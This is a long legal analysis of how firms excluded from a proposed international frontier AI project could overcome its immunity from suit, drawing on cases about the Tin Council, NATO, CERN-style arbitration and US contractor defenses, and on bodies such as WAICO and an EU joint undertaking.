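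The UN had never set up a procedure for claims like theirs. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless ruled unanimously that the Netherlands had not violated Article 6, and said that immunity is not automatically a violation when claimants have no alternative. The court was mainly concerned about peacekeeping. Henquet (2022), in *The third-party liability of international organisations*, quotes its warning that such lawsuits would "allow individual States, through their courts, to interfere" with the UN's key mission. He considers the circumstances special, partly because the UN Charter says that states' duties under the Charter override their duties under other treaties. A joint AI project could not rely on that rule unless the UN Security Council had ordered states to support the project.

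In 2017 the Dutch Supreme Court applied the test to the European Patent Organisation, whose patent office has a large branch near The Hague. Two staff unions complained that the office had blocked their e-mails to employees, restricted strikes and refused to bargain with them. An appeals court had set aside the organisation's immunity in 2015 because the unions themselves could not use the internal complaints system or go on to the International Labour Organization's tribunal. The Dutch justice minister told bailiffs not to enforce that judgment, and the Supreme Court then reversed it. The Supreme Court reasoned that the unions' rights were protected well enough because individual employees and staff representatives could raise the same issues through those procedures.

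This ruling weakens an excluded firm's position, because the alternative does not have to be open to the plaintiff. A project might argue that it is enough that the firm's home government can bring a claim. ESA's convention, for example, allows a member state to take a dispute to an international arbitration tribunal if ESA causes damage outside a contract. But the employees in the patent case were defending their own rights and could file complaints whenever they liked. A government can decline to act for a company, as the tunnel builders learned, and would be especially likely to do so if it had helped set up the project.

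In the commercial case, a group of fuel companies called Supreme sued two NATO headquarters in a Dutch court in 2015 over bills it said they had not paid. It had supplied NATO forces in Afghanistan under contracts with SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Belgium, and a subordinate command in the Netherlands. Gulati (2020), in *The SHAPE v Supreme Litigation*, explains that the contracts were under Dutch law and had no arbitration clause, although another supplier had got one in a similar contract. The only procedure available was a working group, made up entirely of members from the two headquarters, that could release money from a special account in Belgium.

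The trial court let the suit go ahead in 2017 because it could not find that Supreme had a reasonable alternative to suing. Even if Supreme had won, it might not have been able to collect. Kelley Drye's *Dutch Courts Give Judgment on Immunities of NATO Supreme Headquarters* notes that Dutch courts upheld SHAPE's immunity from execution the same year, despite the right of access to a court.

In December 2019 an appeals court restored the immunity from suit. It found no treaty that gave the headquarters such immunity, but thought that customary international law did, because buying fuel was directly connected with a military mission that the UN Security Council had authorized. It held that the headquarters would be immune even if Supreme had no other way to pursue its claim. It added that Supreme could still use the working group or sue the countries that had taken part in the mission.

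Gulati finds it puzzling that immunity should cover an ordinary fuel contract, and objects that a panel made up of the defendant's own people is not independent. He is right about the panel, since it left the customer's staff to decide whether the customer should pay. He suggests that Supreme's experience and its voluntary signing of the contracts may have influenced the judges. He also expected an appeal to the Dutch Supreme Court, but that court's record was discouraging for Supreme. Henquet counted in 2022 that it had upheld immunity from suit in all nine cases it had decided on international organizations, and that the European Court of Human Rights had found no violation in any of its nine.

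Plaintiffs have done better in some other national courts. In 2005 France's highest court for civil cases let a dismissed employee sue the African Development Bank, which had no tribunal for staff disputes when it fired him. In 2009 Belgium's highest court ruled against the Western European Union, a former defense organization. The organization had an appeals commission for staff, but the judges doubted its independence because member governments appointed its members for only two years at a time. Henquet adds that lower Dutch courts have set immunity aside fairly often when plaintiffs had no other remedy.

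### The firm with a contract

If the joint AI project copied CERN's rules, the company's claim over its unpaid software license would go to arbitration. Arbitration can be a real remedy, since the tunnel builders won 44.6 million francs through it. The company would need to include all its losses in the first claim and explain who suffered them, because no court would correct a mistake.

An AI developer should also read the arbitration terms closely. CERN publishes a procedure for disputes over its nondisclosure agreements, the kind of contract a developer would sign before letting a project examine its models. Each side picks an arbitrator, and those two choose a third. The hearings take place in Geneva, and the loser pays all reasonable costs. The award normally stays confidential and cannot be appealed. The arbitrators cannot award interest. At 5% a year, the usual Swiss rate for late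 payment, a firm that won $100 million after five and a half years would lose more than $27 million in interest.

A confidential award would also hide the project's conduct from other firms. If the project had leaked one developer's methods, the next developer to sign the same agreement might never hear about it.

An arbitration clause may not cover every dispute between the two sides. CERN's protocol requires a clause for disputes about the interpretation or performance of the contract. If the project used the company's testing software to win over the company's customers, the arbitrators could probably hear a claim that the project had broken the license, but they might refuse to hear an antitrust claim. The company should ask for a clause that covers all disputes connected with the contract, including tort and antitrust claims.

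Supreme had no arbitration clause, and might have avoided years of litigation if it had got the one its fellow supplier had. Its case suggests that a firm should find out what terms the project has given other suppliers.

An award or judgment could still have some value if the project refused to pay. Henquet points out that the winner may be able to set it off against money the winner owes the organization, or transfer it to somebody else who owes the organization money. A customer that owed the project $50 million for AI services might buy a $50 million award from the firm at a discount and use it to cancel the bill. Whether this worked would depend on the law governing the customer's contract.

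### The firm with no contract

The company's other three claims do not depend on a contract, so no arbitration clause would cover them. The project would still have a general duty, like CERN's, to provide a way to settle private-law disputes. If it declined to arbitrate, the company would have two ways to use Article 6. It could sue the project in Geneva and argue that immunity denied it a court, or it could ask the Swiss government to enforce the duty and then challenge a refusal. If both failed, it could ask the Strasbourg court for a ruling against Switzerland and perhaps compensation from it, but that court could not order the project to do anything. In version A, with the project in the United States, American courts would not have to consider Article 6, because the United States has not joined the Convention.

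The company would first have to show that it was defending a right. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court explained in 2004 that Article 6 covers serious disputes about rights that a person can at least arguably claim under national law, and that no such right exists where an authority has discretion. Trade secret and antitrust claims should meet this test. Swiss courts can apply foreign antitrust law where the damage occurred in a foreign market, as the company's did. A complaint that the project should have chosen the company as a developer would probably fail unless the project's selection rules gave applicants enforceable rights.

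On proportionality, the company could make three arguments that earlier plaintiffs could not. The project would have no Security Council resolution supporting it, whereas the UN had one in the Srebrenica case and NATO had one in Supreme's. The company would never have chosen to deal with the project, so nobody could say it should have negotiated a better contract. And if the headquarters agreement copied CERN's, the project would have broken its promise to deal with private-law disputes.

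The project's best reply would be that the company could sue somebody else. European judges have repeatedly accepted this argument. They told the programmers to sue the firms that had hired them out, and told Supreme to sue the governments whose troops had used its fuel. The company could sue the chipmakers and cloud providers that cut it off, the customers that broke their contracts, and the engineers who took its methods. This is a serious objection to the antitrust claim, because large chipmakers could pay the damages. It is much weaker against the trade secrets claim, because the engineers would not have the money and a judgment against them would not stop the project from using the methods.

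A Swiss court would also know that setting the immunity aside would break Switzerland's agreement with the project. Geneva's position as a host of international organizations depends on keeping such agreements, and the Dutch minister's order to the bailiffs shows that a government may side with the organization even after a court has ruled against it. So the company would more likely lose than win, particularly in Switzerland. Its chances would be best on the trade secrets claim, and in a country like Belgium, if the project had an office there.

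### What a tribunal for outsiders would change

The project's founders could remove most of this risk by setting up a tribunal open to any outsider. A European court would then almost certainly uphold the project's immunity, whether a firm had ignored the tribunal, as the programmers did, or used it and lost, as the tunnel builders did.

The tribunal would not have to meet a high standard. Courts have accepted arbitrators who dismissed a claim without deciding it and, in Supreme's case, a panel of the defendant's own personnel. The Belgian ruling is the main warning that a court may reject a tribunal that is too weak. A cautious founder would appoint the judges for long terms, keep them independent of the project's board and let them hold public hearings.

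This is still a good trade for an excluded firm, which would give up an argument that had not succeeded in any Strasbourg case by 2022 and get a hearing on whether the project had wronged it. Henquet thinks organizations and their members should invest in such remedies anyway, because immunity comes under pressure in national courts when no such remedies exist. A firm could use that point in lobbying, since a project without a tribunal would run some risk of a hostile judgment in each European country where it operated.

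The tribunal's value would depend on its powers and procedures. Firms should be able to bring claims themselves, without a government's help, and the tribunal should be able to review a refusal to admit a developer as well as claims for damages. It would need a right of access to the project's files, because CERN's protocol makes CERN's archives inviolable and an AI project's treaty would probably do the same. The treaty should also let firms that win collect from the project's property if the project does not pay. Above all, the tribunal should be able to order temporary measures within weeks, such as a halt to the use of disputed training methods. The tunnel builders waited five and a half years for their first award, and few AI developers could survive that long without training a new model.

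## The International Tin Council: suing the member states instead

When an organization's immunity blocks a lawsuit, European judges often tell the plaintiff to sue somebody else, and the obvious candidates are the states that created the organization. The International Tin Council was a treaty body in London that propped up the world price of tin. After it ran out of money in October 1985, its creditors sued its members. The creditors lost at every level of the English courts, but the governments still paid them about a third of what they claimed.

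### How the Tin Council ran out of money

Tin-producing and tin-consuming countries founded the Council in 1956 to keep the price of tin within an agreed range. By 1985 its members were Britain, 22 other countries and the European Economic Community. The Council could limit its members' exports, and it ran a "buffer stock", a reserve of tin whose manager bought when prices were low and sold when they were high. Whenever the price was at or below the agreed floor, the manager had to keep buying until it recovered or his funds ran out, unless the Council told him otherwise.

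In the early 1980s the members set the price floor too high. According to *Conduct Unbecoming* (Mallory 1990), the share of world production under the Council's control fell from 74% in 1980 to 52% in 1984, partly because Brazil, a non-member, expanded production while the members held theirs back. Most decisions needed two thirds of the producers' votes and two thirds of the consumers', and the members never agreed to lower the floor. The Council's manager kept buying tin with bank loans and through futures contracts. On October 24, 1985, the Council announced that it could not meet its obligations. Its liabilities were about £900 million ($1.4 billion), and 16 banks and 13 metal brokers bore the losses.

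A joint AI project could get into the same trouble. It would probably order chips and electricity years in advance, and its members might refuse to put in more money if its models disappointed them.

### Arbitration awards that nobody paid

The Council's headquarters agreement with Britain gave it immunity from suit and execution, except for the enforcement of arbitration awards. The agreement also required an arbitration clause in the Council's formal contracts with British firms. Several brokers therefore overcame the Council's immunity easily. J.H. Rayner won an award of about £16 million, Maclaine Watson one of £6 million and Amalgamated Metal Trading one of £5 million.

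The creditors could not collect what they were owed, because the Council had almost nothing left. In 1988 a court made it disclose its assets, which were little more than £100,000 in an administrative account and £5.7 million that members, mainly Nigeria and Zaire, had never paid in. The creditors took the cash, and the Council had to dismiss its staff. Judges had already refused to wind it up like an insolvent company.

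Six banks also sued. Five of them had lent money without an arbitration clause, so the Council was immune from their claims and they could sue only its members.

As Mallory explains, the Court of Appeal held that the members could not claim immunity as states, because the claims concerned commercial transactions and Britain's State Immunity Act of 1978 removed immunity for these. The remaining question was whether the members owed anything. In April 1988 the court decided by two votes to one that they did not, although the judges thought them "at least morally obliged" to give the Council enough money to pay its debts.

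### Why the members were not liable

The creditors appealed to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, which heard 26 days of argument. On October 26, 1989, all five judges ruled for the member states in *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd. v. Australia*, which lawyers usually call *J.H. Rayner v. Department of Trade and Industry*. Lord Templeman and Lord Oliver gave the main reasons.

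The creditors' first argument was that "International Tin Council" was just a name under which the states traded together, like partners in a firm. But a 1972 British government order had given the Council "the legal capacities of a body corporate". Templeman held that this made it a legal person separate from its members. Since only the parties to a contract are liable on it, the Council alone owed the money.

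The creditors then argued that members must pay a legally separate body's debts when it cannot. Some legal systems do impose this kind of liability on a company's members. Partners in a French *société en nom collectif*, for example, are liable for its debts. Oliver replied that English law makes members liable only where legislation provides for it, and the 1972 order did not.

Their best argument was that, under international law, states which set up an organization to trade are liable for its debts unless the treaty provides otherwise. One judge in the Court of Appeal had accepted this, and Oliver admitted that he had at first found it attractive. He rejected it partly because he found no such rule. The scholars who supported one had mostly written after the Council's affairs reached the courts, and they had not settled whether each state would owe the whole debt or only a share.

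Oliver's other reason was that any such liability would come from the tin treaty. In Britain the government makes treaties but only Parliament can change the law, so a treaty gives private people no rights until Parliament incorporates it into law. Parliament had never incorporated this one. Oliver added that English judges would have to ignore even an explicit promise in the treaty to underwrite all the Council's debts. The creditors' claim that the treaty made the Council its members' agent failed on the same principle, as did their request for a receiver who could collect from the members on the Council's behalf.

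Templeman also worried that creditors in London would all demand full payment from the British government, which would then have to recover the other members' shares through diplomacy. American judges might have the same worry about a joint AI project based in the United States.

The ruling on treaties was orthodox, but Templeman's comparison between the Council and an ordinary company was weaker. He said that people who deal with a corporation do so at their own risk unless they get security or guarantees from its members. But a company's creditors can at least have it liquidated, and its directors may be personally liable if they keep trading when they know it cannot pay its debts. The Council's creditors had neither protection. Lord Griffiths agreed with the result "with regret" and thought they had suffered "a grave injustice". He quoted a minister who had assured Parliament in the 1940s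 that it was "inconceivable" that an organization would leave a contractor without redress.

The banks deserve less sympathy than the brokers, whose awards went unpaid. Mallory points out that the banks had demanded tin worth 125% of their loans as security, which lenders don't usually ask of solvent governments. The banks must therefore have known that they were lending to the Council rather than to its member states.

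### What the creditors recovered

In March 1986, the trade minister told Parliament that Britain was prepared to accept its share of the liabilities, but talks between the Council and its creditors had just collapsed (Hansard, 1986). By 1989 the creditors were claiming £513 million. According to press reports that year, they were willing to settle for £225 million and later for £182.5 million, while the members had initially offered £150 million.

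In December 1989, two months after losing in the House of Lords, all the creditors who had sued the governments accepted £182.5 million, about 36% of their claims. No government admitted liability. Britain and Japan paid more than their shares to make up the full amount. Hansard (1990) puts Britain's contribution at no more than £31.79 million.

The creditors therefore lost their main case but still got the sum they had reportedly been ready to accept before the ruling. The governments seem to have paid for diplomatic and reputational reasons more than legal ones, though the creditors could have continued other lawsuits. A chipmaker with an unpaid bill might hope for similar treatment from an AI project's members. A firm complaining about its exclusion could expect less, because nobody disputed that the Tin Council owed the money, whereas the project's members would deny having wronged the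 firm.

### Member responsibility since 1989

International lawyers have mostly sided with the House of Lords. In 1995 the Institute of International Law, a private association of scholars and judges, concluded that states are not liable for an organization's obligations merely because they are members. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, took a similar approach in its articles, reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011). Under Article 62, a member is responsible for an organization's wrongful act only if it has accepted responsibility toward the injured party or led that party to rely on its responsibility. Even then, its responsibility is presumed to be secondary to the organization's.

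Under other articles, a state can be responsible if it knowingly helps an organization break international law, controls the organization as it breaks that law, or uses the organization to evade one of the state's own obligations. Suppose a treaty required Japan to treat Canadian AI developers no worse than Japanese ones, and Japan got the project to adopt a rule excluding Canadians. Canada could argue that Japan had used the project to evade the treaty.

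The articles are not a treaty. According to *The Articles on the Responsibility of International Organisations*, the UN General Assembly "took note" of them in December 2011, which does not make them binding. They also concern breaches of international law, and an unpaid software license is normally only a breach of contract. The Canadian developer in the example would usually need its government to bring the claim, unless the treaty let investors go to arbitration themselves.

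The provision on reliance could still help a supplier in negotiations. If a cabinet secretary told cloud providers that the United States stood behind the project's bills, they could quote the statement later. A signed guarantee would be much better. The tin treaty did provide for government guarantees, but they made members liable only to the Council. The guarantee should name the supplier, so that the supplier can sue the government that signed without relying on the treaty.

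### Foreign member states

The company shut out of the joint AI project might prefer to sue the other member states in an American court. Those states would be immune under the FSIA unless one of its exceptions applied, usually the one for commercial activity. Suing a state has an advantage over suing a treaty body that no president has designated, because the FSIA provides ways to serve a state and, under *Devas*, does not require the company to prove minimum contacts.

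The company would do best to sue over something the state itself did. If Japan's government signed a contract reserving a chipmaker's output for the project, the contract would look commercial, though the company would still have to show a direct effect in the United States. Japan would be immune from a suit over its own ban on frontier training.

If Japan had merely voted for the project to sign the chip contract, the company would face the same problem as the Tin Council's creditors. American law also presumes that a body with its own legal identity is separate from its owners. In *First National City Bank v. Bancec* (1983), a case about a Cuban state bank, the Supreme Court allowed exceptions where the owner controls the body so extensively that the body is its agent, or where treating them as separate would cause fraud or injustice. A court might apply the same test to a treaty body.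 But under Forethought's design, the eight members other than the United States would hold an average of 6% of the votes each, and none of them could plausibly control the project.

### The US government

The company cannot sue the US government without its consent, which Congress gives by statute. Four statutes are relevant:

- **The Administrative Procedure Act** lets courts review the decisions of federal agencies, such as the refusal of a license, and set them aside. It does not allow damages.
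- **The Tucker Act** allows claims for money over broken government contracts, and over property the government has taken for public use. Large claims go to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington.
- **The Federal Tort Claims Act** allows damages for many wrongs by federal employees. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* mentions its exception for discretionary functions. Like the FSIA's tort exception, it also excludes interference with contract rights.
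- **Section 1498 of Title 28** allows compensation when the government uses a patent or copyright without permission.

None of them allows antitrust damages against the government.

### The project's officials

Suing the project's staff would not get around its immunity. The IOIA, as reprinted on GovInfo, protects staff from "suit and legal process" over their official acts, even commercial ones. A project salesperson who persuaded the company's customers to break their contracts would be immune even if the project was not.

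Under the IOIA, a person gets immunity only after the State Department has accepted a notification of their position, so the company should check whether it has. The project can waive the immunity of its staff, and a foreign government can waive that of its representatives. Another part of the statute, on GovInfo, lets the president withdraw immunity from an organization's officers and employees without withdrawing the organization's own. A president could therefore punish an abusive manager while keeping the project safe from lawsuits.

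The engineers who took the company's training methods are more exposed to a lawsuit. If they copied files before they left, they were still working for the company, so the copying could not have been an official act for the project. Using the methods later, on a manager's orders, probably was an official act. The company could seek damages for the copying, but it would have trouble getting a court order limiting what the engineers could do at work.

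The immunity could also make other lawsuits harder. If a court read "legal process" in the IOIA as broadly as Judge Keenan did in PanAmSat's case, a company suing a chipmaker might be unable to question the project's staff about the deal.

### Contractors and the two rulings of 2026

The companies hired to develop the project's models would have money to pay damages and no IOIA immunity of their own. Their usual defense would come from *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction* (1940). The US government had hired a construction company to build dikes in the Missouri River, and the work washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable because it had done what the government validly authorized. A contractor loses this protection if it exceeds its authority or if the government had no power to grant it.

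In *GEO Group v. Menocal* (February 25, 2026), the Supreme Court considered whether *Yearsley* also protects contractors from being sued at all. GEO runs an immigration detention center in Colorado for the government. A former detainee, Alejandro Menocal, sued over rules that required detainees to clean common areas without pay, under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and allowed them to do other work for $1 a day. The trial judge found that the government's contract did not require GEO to adopt these rules. GEO wanted to appeal immediately, as a defendant with immunity can.

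All nine justices agreed that it could not. Justice Elena Kagan explained in her opinion, on FindLaw, that *Yearsley* is a defense to liability because it protects a contractor only for acting lawfully, while immunity protects a defendant whether or not it broke the law. She added that a government's immunity does not generally pass to its agents. Because *Yearsley* is not an immunity, a contractor that loses a *Yearsley* motion must normally go through the trial before it can appeal, so it cannot delay a case as PAHO did.

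The second ruling concerned a 2016 bombing at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan. The military required its contractors to hire Afghans, and a subcontractor of Fluor employed Ahmad Nayeb, who was secretly working for the Taliban. Nayeb built a bomb on the base and killed five people with it. The Army put most of the blame on Fluor because it had failed to supervise and escort him as its contract required. Winston Hencely, a soldier who was badly injured when he confronted Nayeb, sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts dismissed the suit because it arose from combat activities under military command.

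In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court revived Hencely's claims by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that federal law did not displace them, because the government had neither ordered nor authorized the conduct Hencely complained about. In an example he borrowed from an earlier case, the government orders an air conditioner with a certain cooling capacity and leaves the design to the manufacturer, who must still follow state safety law. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military, and that a jury might judge wartime decisions using sensitive documents.

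The reasoning about the air conditioner largely applies to the trade secrets claim. If the project asked a developer for a model that reached a certain score and let the developer choose the method, the developer would be responsible for choosing to use stolen techniques. The case would be closer to *Yearsley* if a US agency had told the developer to use them. The government can take private property for public use if it pays, so it might be able to authorize the use and leave the owner of the trade secrets to seek compensation under the Tucker Act.

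An order from the project should give a developer less protection than one from the US government. *Yearsley* concerned work for the US government, and a treaty body has no general power to take property in the United States. A developer might instead claim to share the project's immunity. In *Butters v. Vance International* (2000), the Fourth Circuit gave such protection to an American security company that had followed the Saudi government's orders. But in 2021 the Ninth Circuit refused immunity to NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker that said it had acted for foreign governments. Kagan's opinion also makes *Butters* harder to rely on.

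For the antitrust claim, the company should find out who asked for exclusivity. If the developer only needed chips for the project but used its position to cut off a competitor's supply, it went beyond its instructions. *Hencely* would not decide that claim, because *Hencely* concerned state law and the main antitrust laws are federal, but the limits of *Yearsley* should lead to the same result.

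Congress could override all of this. Thomas noted that it had expressly protected contractors that carried out atomic weapons tests. The bill approving a joint AI project might well include similar protection, since developers would ask for it before they signed. An excluded firm should oppose that provision.

### Could the suits go on without the project?

A judge might dismiss any of these suits because the project was not a party, as Judge Keenan first did in PanAmSat's case. This risk is unlikely to matter if the project has only restrictive immunity and the claim is commercial, because the company can sue the project too. It matters most if a treaty gives the project absolute immunity.

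A claim for damages should usually be able to proceed without the project, whether it is against a developer for using the company's trade secrets, the engineers for copying its files, or Japan over a chip contract that Japan signed itself. If the company tried to hold Japan liable for the project's own contract, Japan would have a better argument that the case could not fairly proceed without the project.

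Asking for a court order is riskier. If the company asked a judge to cancel an exclusive contract between a chipmaker and the project, the judge would almost certainly want both parties to the contract in court. An order forbidding a developer to use certain methods could stop the project's training run, so the project would have a strong interest in that case too. The company might do better to ask for damages and an order covering only the products the developer sells on its own account.

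A challenge to the license refusal is harder to predict, even though the US government would be the defendant and would probably defend its own decision. In *Diné Citizens Against Ruining Our Environment v. Bureau of Indian Affairs* (2019), environmental groups challenged federal approvals for a coal mine owned by a Navajo Nation company. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the case because the company was immune and the government did not fully share the company's interests. If the United States held most of the votes in the AI project, its interests and the project's would be much closer. The excluded company should also challenge only the refusal of its own license, since a ruling that it may train models would threaten the project less than one that struck down the whole ban.

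## The immunity of existing and proposed AI bodies

An excluded firm's chance of getting a hearing depends heavily on the legal form of the body that excludes it. The newest treaty-based AI organization, in Shanghai, will not develop frontier models. The proposed bodies that would develop them range from an EU research body, which firms could sue in the EU courts, to treaty bodies whose designers have hardly discussed lawsuits.

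### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The ministry describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai. Eight more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Cao and Sun (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement. Kazakov (2026) reported in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* that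 Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month.

It is unclear whether the agreement is in force or how much immunity it gives WAICO. The official announcements summarize the agreement without reproducing its text, and they do not mention how many approvals it needs or a headquarters agreement with China. CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) names some of the subjects the agreement covers, such as WAICO's purposes, structure and membership. Immunity is not among them, but the list is incomplete, and the members might deal with immunity in a separate agreement.

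China has accepted broad immunity for at least one organization it hosts. Under the charter of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing, outsiders can sue the bank over its borrowing, guarantees and dealings in securities, but over little else unless it waives its immunity. A similar clause would stop a software company from suing WAICO in Shanghai over an unpaid license. Since 2024 a Chinese statute has let plaintiffs sue foreign states over commercial activity, but it does not cover international organizations.

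A developer would have less to complain about with WAICO than with a joint AI project. According to CCTV News, WAICO will train people, support joint research, match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encourage members to build open-source AI together. Joining is not supposed to put unnecessary limits on a country's own AI development. So WAICO would have no training ban to enforce or licenses to refuse. It could still hurt an American developer by steering governments toward Chinese suppliers, or by distributing an open-source model that contained the developer's stolen code.

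As the law stands, no president could designate WAICO under the IOIA, because the United States does not participate in the organization. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, plus 10 African and 12 Asian countries, as founding members. American membership looks unlikely, since Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, compares the rivalry between the United States and China over AI to the Cold War. In an American court, WAICO would therefore be in much the same position as OPEC. Because all its members are foreign states, it would have a better argument than Forethought's project that it is its members' joint agency, but that status would bring only restrictive immunity.

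The developer's main difficulty would be getting WAICO into court. China does not accept service by mail, so the Chinese authorities would have to deliver the complaint. WAICO may also have no office or customers in the United States, in which case an American court might lack jurisdiction over it. If the developer's code had been stolen, the developer would probably do better to sue an American company selling products built with the code. A complaint about steering would be weaker wherever the developer brought it. American antitrust law can cover harm to exporters, but each government would say that it had chosen the AI it wanted for its own hospitals and schools.

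In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang proposes making WAICO much more powerful, with binding safety standards, compliance monitoring, and two subsidiary bodies, one to pool computing power and one to evaluate frontier models. Huang would give developing countries equal votes and civil society groups an advisory council, but does not discuss immunity from suit or complaints by companies. A developer whose model failed an evaluation might lose its customers in every member country. American judges who followed *Rosenkrantz*, the case about the blacklisted contractors, would probably treat the evaluation as regulation, so the body would keep any immunity it had. Huang suggests a separate protocol for each subsidiary body, and the protocol on evaluations would be a sensible place to give developers a right of appeal.

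### An EU joint undertaking

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, recommends a European "CERN for AI" in the form of a joint undertaking. A joint undertaking is a research body that the EU sets up by regulation under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, not a treaty organization like CERN. One of them, EuroHPC in Luxembourg, already buys supercomputers and supports centers where companies can train AI models. Industry groups and countries outside the EU can join a joint undertaking, but EU law governs it and the EU's courts can review its actions.

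A developer that the laboratory turned away could bring an action for annulment in the EU's General Court, and could appeal from there to the Court of Justice on points of law. Under Article 263 of the treaty, a company can challenge an act in three situations:

1. The act is addressed to the company.
2. The act is of direct and individual concern to it.
3. The act is a general rule other than legislation, is of direct concern to the company, and needs no further measures to put it into effect.

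A rejected applicant has standing because the rejection is addressed to it. In *Nexans France v. Fusion for Energy* (2013), a cable maker challenged the rejection of its bid by the joint undertaking that supplies Europe's share of the ITER fusion reactor. The General Court considered the challenge without either side having to argue about immunity.

A developer that never applied is much worse off. "Direct concern" means roughly that the act changes the company's legal position without leaving anyone a choice about how to carry it out. "Individual concern" is harder to show. In *Plaumann v. Commission* (1963), a German fruit importer challenged a decision about the duty on clementines. The Court of Justice refused to hear the challenge because anybody could go into the business of importing clementines. By the same reasoning, a developer could not challenge the laboratory's grant to a rival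 merely because it also made AI models. The developer would have to show that the grant affected it differently from other developers, for instance by badly damaging its market position. A developer that wants to keep the option of suing should therefore apply, even if it expects a refusal.

The developer would have only about two months to sue. It could argue that the laboratory had exceeded its powers, broken procedural rules, misused its powers or breached EU law. If the developer won, the court would cancel the decision but would not order the laboratory to admit the developer. The laboratory would decide again and might still refuse, giving better reasons.

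Foreign companies can use this procedure too, and in 2021 the Court of Justice even let Venezuela challenge EU sanctions. But an American developer would probably lose if the laboratory's founding regulation limited participation to companies that Europeans control, as the EU often does for sensitive research programs.

EU judges can suspend a decision while a case against it is pending, which matters to a company that cannot wait years for a ruling. They usually refuse if the only harm is financial, unless the company might not survive. Since *Commission v. Vanbreda* (2015), they have been more willing to grant suspensions to rejected bidders who have a strong case and apply before the contract is signed. A developer competing for a research contract might benefit from this, but one that objected to the laboratory's cheap AI services probably would not.

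A developer can bring a separate action for damages even if it was never an applicant. It must prove that the laboratory seriously breached a rule meant to protect parties like it, and that the breach directly caused a loss. This action suits the trade secrets claim, because the loss comes directly from the laboratory's use of the secrets. Lost profits from exclusion would be much harder to recover. When the European Commission unlawfully blocked a merger between Schneider Electric and Legrand, Schneider sought about €1.7 billion. After years of litigation, it was entitled only to some of the costs of the second merger review.

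Contract claims go to whichever court the contract names. If it names none, they go to the national courts, since being an EU body is not a defense there. So the company in the running example could sue over its unpaid software license much as it would sue any other customer. But it would need the Court of Justice's permission to seize the laboratory's property.

The Centre for Future Generations' design would also leave rival developers free to train their own models. The EU could ban training separately, and a developer would find such a ban very hard to challenge directly. In *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami v. Parliament and Council* (2013), the Court of Justice held that seal hunters could not use the easier third route against an EU ban on selling seal products, because the ban was legislation, so they would have had to show individual concern. The usual alternative is to challenge a national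 authority's enforcement of the ban and ask the national court to refer the question of its validity to the Court of Justice.

### A CERN for AI created by treaty

Other researchers, including some at Chatham House, a London foreign policy institute, discuss an AI laboratory with its own treaty, which would be closer to the real CERN. Britain, Canada or Japan could then be founding members on equal terms without accepting the authority of the EU's courts. This would leave a rejected developer much worse off. If the founders copied CERN's rules, a supplier would be entitled to arbitration, but a developer with no contract would have to persuade either the laboratory to arbitrate or a European judge to set aside the laboratory's immunity.

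The developer might also complain to the European Commission that the laboratory had broken EU antitrust law. An Italian maker of air traffic control equipment made such a complaint about Eurocontrol, the treaty organization that coordinates European air traffic, objecting to how it set technical standards and bought prototypes. The Commission rejected the complaint, and the company sued. In *SELEX v. Commission* (2009), the Court of Justice held that none of this was economic activity, so antitrust law did not apply. A laboratory that only did research would probably get the same result, but antitrust law would apply to one that sold access to its models. Even then, the Commission might be unable to collect a fine if the laboratory had immunity from execution.

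The International Space Station is another model. Huang explains that each partner keeps jurisdiction over its own parts of the station and that the partners waive claims against one another. In an AI project built this way, Canada could own and run the data centers on its territory, and a developer with a complaint about them could sue under Canadian law. The waiver would not bind a firm outside the project, but it could bind suppliers, because the space station's waiver extends to the partners' contractors and covers most claims for damage. It has an exception for intellectual property, which an AI developer would want to keep.

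### Projects led by the United States

Forethought's plan, which grew out of work by Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill on Intelsat, gives figures for votes and investment and describes the training ban in some detail. It does not appear to specify the project's immunity or provide a way for outsiders to bring claims. Copying Intelsat's founding agreement would not fill these gaps, because its promise of immunity was vague and it provided arbitration for disputes within the organization but not for competitors' complaints.

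If the founders gave the project no further immunity, it would have only the restrictive immunity of a designated organization, but a company would still have trouble challenging its exclusion. Forethought's idea of inviting only companies worth more than $1 trillion would make a challenge even harder. A developer worth $900 billion would not qualify however good its safety record was, and the project would answer that its members had written the threshold into the treaty. If the project were an EU joint undertaking, the developer could at least ask a judge whether the threshold was proportionate.

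Hausenloy and colleagues propose a single worldwide facility, which would leave an excluded firm in a worse position because every member state would enforce the facility's monopoly. They do not seem to discuss lawsuits either. If a cloud company blocked the firm's training run, the firm would mostly have to challenge its own government's order to the cloud company.

The 2025 proposal for a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western AI companies also appears to leave the question of lawsuits open, and the answer would depend on how the partners organized themselves. If they only signed contracts with one another, there would be no international organization to claim immunity, and an excluded firm could sue the companies directly. The companies might then seek protection under the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act gives companies a defense against antitrust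 suits for actions under a voluntary agreement that the US government has approved for national defense, as long as they follow the agreement's terms.

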